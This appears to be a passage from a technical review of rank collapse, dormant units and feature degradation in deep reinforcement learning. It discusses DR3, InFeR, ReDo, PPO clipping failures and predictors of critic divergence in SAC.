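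Their theory offers a reason. Near a solution with zero TD error, and under simplifying assumptions about the noise in the updates, training favors solutions that minimize

R = Σ ‖∇Q(s, a)‖² − γ Σ ∇Q(s, a)·∇Q(s′, a′)

where ∇Q is the gradient of an estimate with respect to the network's weights. For the output layer alone, these gradients are simply the features. The first sum, which also appears in supervised learning, favors short feature vectors. The second comes from bootstrapping and favors large dot products.

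If every next pair also appears in the data as a current pair, as with offline SARSA, lengthening its feature vector also raises the first sum, which adds up the squared lengths. The dot products in the second sum then cannot outweigh the squared lengths, and R is lowest when the features are small. An action absent from the data appears only in the second sum, so the network can lower R by making that action's features longer. For example, if φ(s, a) has length 1 and φ(s′, a′) has length 10 in the same direction, the transition contributes 1 − 0.99 × 10 = −8.9 to R. If the next pair were in the data, its squared length would add 100.

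The remedy, also called DR3, adds the sum of the dot products to the loss as a penalty. On Atari, it improved the median score of CQL by 31.5%, against 14.1% for the earlier rank penalty. The researchers took the 14.1% figure from the 2020 paper instead of running the two methods side by side, so the comparison is approximate. They also started CQL from a network that scored about 5,000 on Asterix. Further training reduced the score to about 2,000 without the new penalty and about 4,300 with it.

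With DQN and CQL, the DR3 penalty also prevented rank collapse, although it has no term that rewards a high rank. With REM, an offline algorithm that trains many value estimates on shared features, the penalty lowered the rank but raised the average normalized score from 25.9 to 60.2 with 5% of the data. *DR3* states that "a higher srank does not imply a better return", where srank is its name for effective rank. It interprets the 2020 paper as linking only extremely low ranks to poor performance.

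The REM result is possible because rank and co-adaptation measure different things. A batch of 100 very different game positions can have a high rank even if each position has almost the same features as the one that follows it in the game. Effective rank also does not depend on the size of the features, whereas dot products grow with it. On Atari, consecutive features pointed in nearly the same direction whether or not performance was deteriorating, so their size may matter more than their direction. The DR3 penalty, like the rank penalty, can therefore work by shrinking the features.

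Co-adaptation is not a reliable guide to performance either. In *A Closer Look at Offline RL Agents*, Fu, Wu and Boulet compared four offline algorithms on simulated robot tasks. On one running task, the best agent was COMBO, which supplements the dataset with experience from a learned model of the environment. It had the lowest effective rank of the four and the largest dot products. The algorithms differ in many respects, so this doesn't show that either property is harmless, but choosing the agent with the highest rank or the smallest dot products would have missed the best one.

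### The continuing dispute over bootstrapping

Qiao, Yue and colleagues (2026) returned to bootstrapping as a source of instability, but gave a larger role to the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. In *AdamO*, they analyzed TD learning with Adam, a widely used optimizer that averages past gradients. They treated the network's gradients and preferred actions as fixed late in training, which makes the TD error follow a linear rule from step to step. The error then shrinks to zero if and only if the spectral radius of the update matrix, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1.

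Qiao and colleagues argue that collapse is much less common in supervised learning because it lacks the feedback from moving targets. Their account fits the finding that BC tolerates higher learning rates than TD learning does. But they study value collapse, in which the estimates become extreme and unusable, rather than a fall in effective rank. The optimizer is also unlikely to explain the tandem results, because the gap between active and passive agents remained when Ostrovski and colleagues switched to Adam.

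These findings are compatible if bootstrapping amplifies errors that begin elsewhere. Overestimating an action's value can mislead the agent even without bootstrapping, and bootstrapping makes the problem worse by spreading the error through the targets.

The most direct earlier test of rank was the 2020 paper's rank penalty, which improved the returns of offline DQN. Gulcehre and colleagues do not report repeating this test, either in the original setting or across their wider range of learning rates and activation functions. Their counterexamples show that a high rank does not guarantee a good return, but they do not explain why the penalty helped.

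## Evidence from agents that collect their own data

The 2022 study tested the rank collapse hypothesis mainly with Q-learning on fixed datasets. Most RL agents learn online, from data they collect as they train, and many use algorithms other than Q-learning. An online agent can correct an overestimate of an action's value by trying the action, but its training is unstable in another way because the states it visits and the rewards it should expect both change as its behavior improves.

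### Different measures of rank

Studies of online agents do not all define rank in the same way, so a rank of 20 in one paper may describe very different features from a rank of 20 in another. Three common measures disagree about the matrix from the earlier example, whose singular values are 90, 5, 3, 1.5 and 0.5:

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sum-based | Number of singular values needed to reach 99% of their sum | 4 |
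| Variance-based | Number needed to exceed 99% of the sum of their squares | 1 |
| Entropy-based | exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is each singular value's share of the sum | 1.55 |

The variance-based result is 1 because 90² (8,100) alone makes up 99.6% of the sum of the squares. If the five singular values were equal, all three measures would give 5.

These measures depend only on the ratios between singular values. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, used a measure that also depends on the size of the singular values. It divides each one by the square root of the number of states and counts the results above a fixed threshold, 0.01 in their experiments. With 10,000 states, the example matrix has a rank of 4 by this measure. If every feature shrank to a tenth of its size, the rank would fall to 1.

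Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, tracked five rank measures while training online agents. The average correlations between pairs of measures ranged from 0.51 to 0.99, so the measures tend to rise and fall together within a run, even though their absolute values are not comparable.

*The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses "rank collapse" to refer to a different matrix, the neural tangent kernel, which describes how strongly an update on one input changes the output for another. Its theory does not directly concern the rank of the features.

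### Capacity loss and dormant units

Lyle and colleagues examined whether online agents gradually lose the ability to learn. They saved copies of three kinds of Q-learning agent during training and gave each copy the new task of reproducing the outputs of a randomly initialized network. In most Atari games, later copies did this slightly worse than earlier ones, a decline the researchers call capacity loss.

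They also compared rank with score in games where Rainbow, the extended version of DQN, performs worse than humans. Agents with low rank scored less than half the human average, and those with high rank tended to do better. One agent on a modified version of Pong learned the game only after its rank recovered from a collapse. The researchers concluded that a high enough rank appeared to be necessary for progress but not sufficient.

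Scarce rewards could explain part of this pattern. In a simplified model, Lyle and colleagues proved that features shrink to zero when an agent receives no reward. An agent that never finds a reward would then have both a low score and a low rank, even if the low rank did not cause the low score.

Their remedy, InFeR, adds extra outputs to the network and trains them to stay close to scaled-up copies of their initial values. It improved Rainbow's average performance across 57 games, with a large gain on Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare. Giving the output layer additional random features provided more directions to work with but did not help, so the benefit seems to come from how InFeR changes learning in the earlier layers.

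Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) studied individual units in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They call a unit dormant if its average activation is at or below a chosen fraction of its layer's average. When that fraction is zero, a dormant ReLU unit is dead, at least for the inputs in the batch. The number of dormant units grew during DQN training, both online and on a fixed dataset. It fell when the researchers replaced the moving targets with fixed random ones, which suggests that changing targets are a major cause.

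Removing the dormant units during training did not change the agents' returns, which is unsurprising because those units output zero. But the units might be useful for later learning, so Sokar and colleagues developed ReDo, which periodically gives dormant units new incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero. ReDo improved DQN's scores across 17 Atari games when the agent made many updates per step of experience. On the one game where they measured rank, the sum-based measure rose only from 449 to 471. Neither value is close to collapse, so there is little reason to attribute the better scores to higher rank.

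### Collapse in a policy-gradient method

Moalla and colleagues test more closely what happens during collapse. Their study, which comes from Gulcehre's own research group at EPFL, examines proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO is a policy-gradient method, so it trains a network, the actor, to output action probabilities directly instead of choosing the action with the highest estimated value. A second network, the critic, estimates future reward, and PPO makes an action more likely if its outcome was better than the critic's estimate.

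PPO collects a batch of experience, makes several passes over it, then discards it. The researchers varied the number of passes on six Atari games and four robot tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They ran each robot task with both ReLU and tanh networks, which gives eight MuJoCo settings.

The actor's rank declined in five of the six Atari games and seven of the eight MuJoCo settings. More passes over each batch made it decline faster. Performance eventually collapsed in three of the Atari games and three of the four robot tasks. In the game Phoenix, the critic's rank was still high when the actor failed, so a collapsed critic was not responsible. Because the actor has no TD loss, its collapse adds to the evidence from behavior cloning that a network can collapse without bootstrapping from its own outputs.

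In the Atari runs that collapsed completely, almost every unit in the actor's last hidden layer was dead. The output then depended only on the constants in the output layer, and the actor gave every action nearly the same probability in every state. Such an agent cannot react to what it sees, so a feature collapse this extreme does rule out good performance in any game that requires a reaction.

### Why collapsed features defeat clipping

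PPO has a safeguard that should prevent such sudden changes. For each action in the batch, it tracks the ratio

ratio = new probability of the action / probability when the agent collected the data

In the Atari experiments, the clipping limits were 0.9 and 1.1. Once the ratio for a good action rises above 1.1, PPO sets the gradient from that state to zero, so that state no longer contributes to raising the action's probability. Clipping works only if updates for other states have little effect on this one, which is a reasonable assumption when different states have different features.

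The assumption fails when the features have collapsed to a single direction. Suppose that there are two actions and one live feature φ, which equals 1 in state x and 3 in state y. The probability of the first action is

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−dφ))

where d is the difference between the two actions' output weights. If d starts at 0, the probability is 0.5 in both states, and clipping should stop it at 0.55. To reach 0.55 in state x, training must raise d to about 0.2. But at that value of d, the probability in state y is 0.65, and its ratio is 1.29. Clipping turns off the gradient from y, but the gradient from x keeps pushing y's probability up.

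Moalla and colleagues found signs of the same failure in real training runs. Around collapse, ratios that had passed the lower limit fell much further below it. Rank did not correlate significantly with these violations while it was high, but on Atari the violations became severe when rank fell to single digits. The researchers argue that poor features weaken the safeguard, and that the resulting uncontrolled updates damage the features further. The actor also loses its ability to fit new targets, which would explain why it does not recover.

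They therefore claim that features and performance are causally connected mainly around the point of collapse, and "not necessarily throughout training". They still recommend protecting the features from the start, because the deterioration that leads to collapse is gradual.

### Protecting the features

To test this account, the researchers added a penalty called proximal feature optimization (PFO):

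penalty = average of Σ ‖z_new(s) − z_old(s)‖²

Here z(s) contains the inputs to the activation functions of the last hidden layer, computed by the current network and by the network that collected the data. The sum runs over the states in an episode. PFO limits how much the features change while the agent trains on one batch. It acts on the values before the ReLU because a dead unit would block the gradient of a penalty on its output.

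On Phoenix and another Atari game, NameThisGame, PFO raised the rank, reduced the number of dead units and kept the ratios closer to their limits. Performance no longer collapsed in any of the 15 runs per game. This is good evidence that stabilizing the features can prevent failure. It does not isolate the effect of rank, because PFO also limits changes to the policy, which could stabilize training by itself. Tests of DR3 and the original rank penalty do not isolate the effect of rank either.

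Another intervention shows more clearly that agents can perform well without high rank. When the actor and critic shared all layers except the last, both the highest and lowest ranks disappeared on Phoenix and NameThisGame. The agents settled at low ranks without collapsing, and their returns stayed about the same or improved. On Gravitar, where rewards are rare, the same change made both rank and performance collapse. Sharing layers also became harmful on Phoenix when the researchers randomly hid 90% of the rewards.

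These results agree with the 2022 finding that rank can distinguish failed agents from working ones but does not order the working ones by performance. They also explain how collapsed features can cause failure in one algorithm, and suggest that failure becomes a risk when rank falls to roughly single digits. That boundary is specific to these experiments. It is based on the variance-based measure, which can give much lower numbers than the sum-based one, and the researchers suggest that it may be related to the number of available actions. Agents can also recover from a single-digit rank, as some offline DQN agents did early in training.

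### Dormant critics that keep learning

The largest of these studies, *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, September 2026), examines the critic. It reports 612 training runs on five MuJoCo tasks. Most used Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an online method whose critic is a Q-network trained by bootstrapping. To get enough failures to study, the researchers made the critics eight times as wide as usual, left out the normalization layers that often stabilize large networks, and ran between 2 and 16 updates per step of experience.

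They tried to predict divergence, a failure in which the value estimates grow out of control. They stopped a run automatically when the critic's loss exceeded 100 million or the magnitude of its average estimate exceeded 1 million. They measured rank with the entropy-based definition.

On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, more than three quarters of the units in the critic's last hidden layer were dormant, yet the guard never stopped a run. At 16 updates per step, the median rank fell from about 415 to 120 when learning began. The median return still rose from about 25 between steps 20,000 and 30,000 to 426 at step 60,000.

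The lost units may still have slowed learning. When the researchers reinitialized the critics every 8,000 steps, the median return at step 60,000 was 1,229, against 506 for the matching runs without resets. But a reset also erases everything the critic has learned, including its mistakes, so the higher return does not show that dormancy was the problem. Of four HalfCheetah runs that continued to 200,000 steps, three ended at or near their best return. The fourth ended far below its best and was the only one whose value estimates had grown large.

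### Which signals predict divergence

On two walking tasks, Walker2d and Ant, some runs with four updates per step diverged within 80,000 steps and others did not, although runs on the same task differed only in their random seeds. To compare warning signs, Bu and colleagues tried to use measurements at step 15,000 to predict which runs would diverge. They scored each signal by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a run that diverged above one that did not, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

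| Signal at step 15,000 | Walker2d (31 of 64 runs diverged) | Ant (11 of 32 runs diverged) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of value estimates | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Fall in rank after learning starts | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Share of dormant units | 0.38 | 0.37 |

Dormancy did no better than chance. Its scores fall below 0.5 because testing each run against a model fitted to the other runs lowers the scores of uninformative signals. Without that step, dormancy scored 0.53 on Walker2d and 0.43 on Ant.

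The fall in rank predicted divergence about as well as the growth of the value estimates, with overlapping margins of error on both tasks. The fall is measured from the highest rank reached after learning begins, so it excludes the initial drop. HalfCheetah critics had a large initial drop but lost only 5–10% of their rank afterwards. This supports the caution in the 2022 paper, which found that an early collapse can accompany normal learning. A further fall later in training can still be a warning of divergence.

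It is less clear that the falling rank causes the divergence. In 24 diverging runs with more frequent measurements, the value estimates always departed from their earlier trend before the guard stopped the run. The rank did so in only 14 of those runs, at about the same time as the estimates. Rapidly growing values could instead lower the rank by stretching the features along one direction.

The fall in rank is also hard to compare across tasks. With two updates per step on Ant, the median critic lost 61% of its rank after learning began, and no run diverged within 30,000 steps. With eight updates per step on Walker2d, the median critic lost only 33% of its rank, but all eight runs diverged. As in the offline sweeps, rank is more useful for comparing similar runs than for comparing different settings.

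The forecasts show that rank can help predict unstable values, but they do not test whether it predicts return, because a run that diverges does not necessarily have a low return. On Walker2d, the runs that diverged had reached a median best return of 486, compared with 424 for the others. On Ant, no run at four updates per step ever recorded a positive return, whether or not it diverged. The results also depend on the unusually large critics. At 16 updates per step on Walker2d, all 10 runs with the wide networks diverged within 30,000 steps, while none of the 24 runs with standard networks and smaller batches diverged in 40,000.

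A comparison of two critic designs comes closer to testing whether rank predicts return. Bu and colleagues trained 32 pairs of Walker2d agents. In each pair, one agent had a plain critic and the other had a critic with layer normalization, which rescales the activations within each layer. Normalization kept nearly all units active and reduced the median fall in rank from about 25% to 5%. Seventeen of the plain critics diverged, but none of the normalized ones did. In the 15 pairs where neither critic diverged, however, the normalized agents earned a median return of 85, compared with 252 for the plain agents. Layer normalization changes much more than rank, so this does not show that a high rank is harmful. The runs were also short, and the normalized agents might have caught up with longer training.
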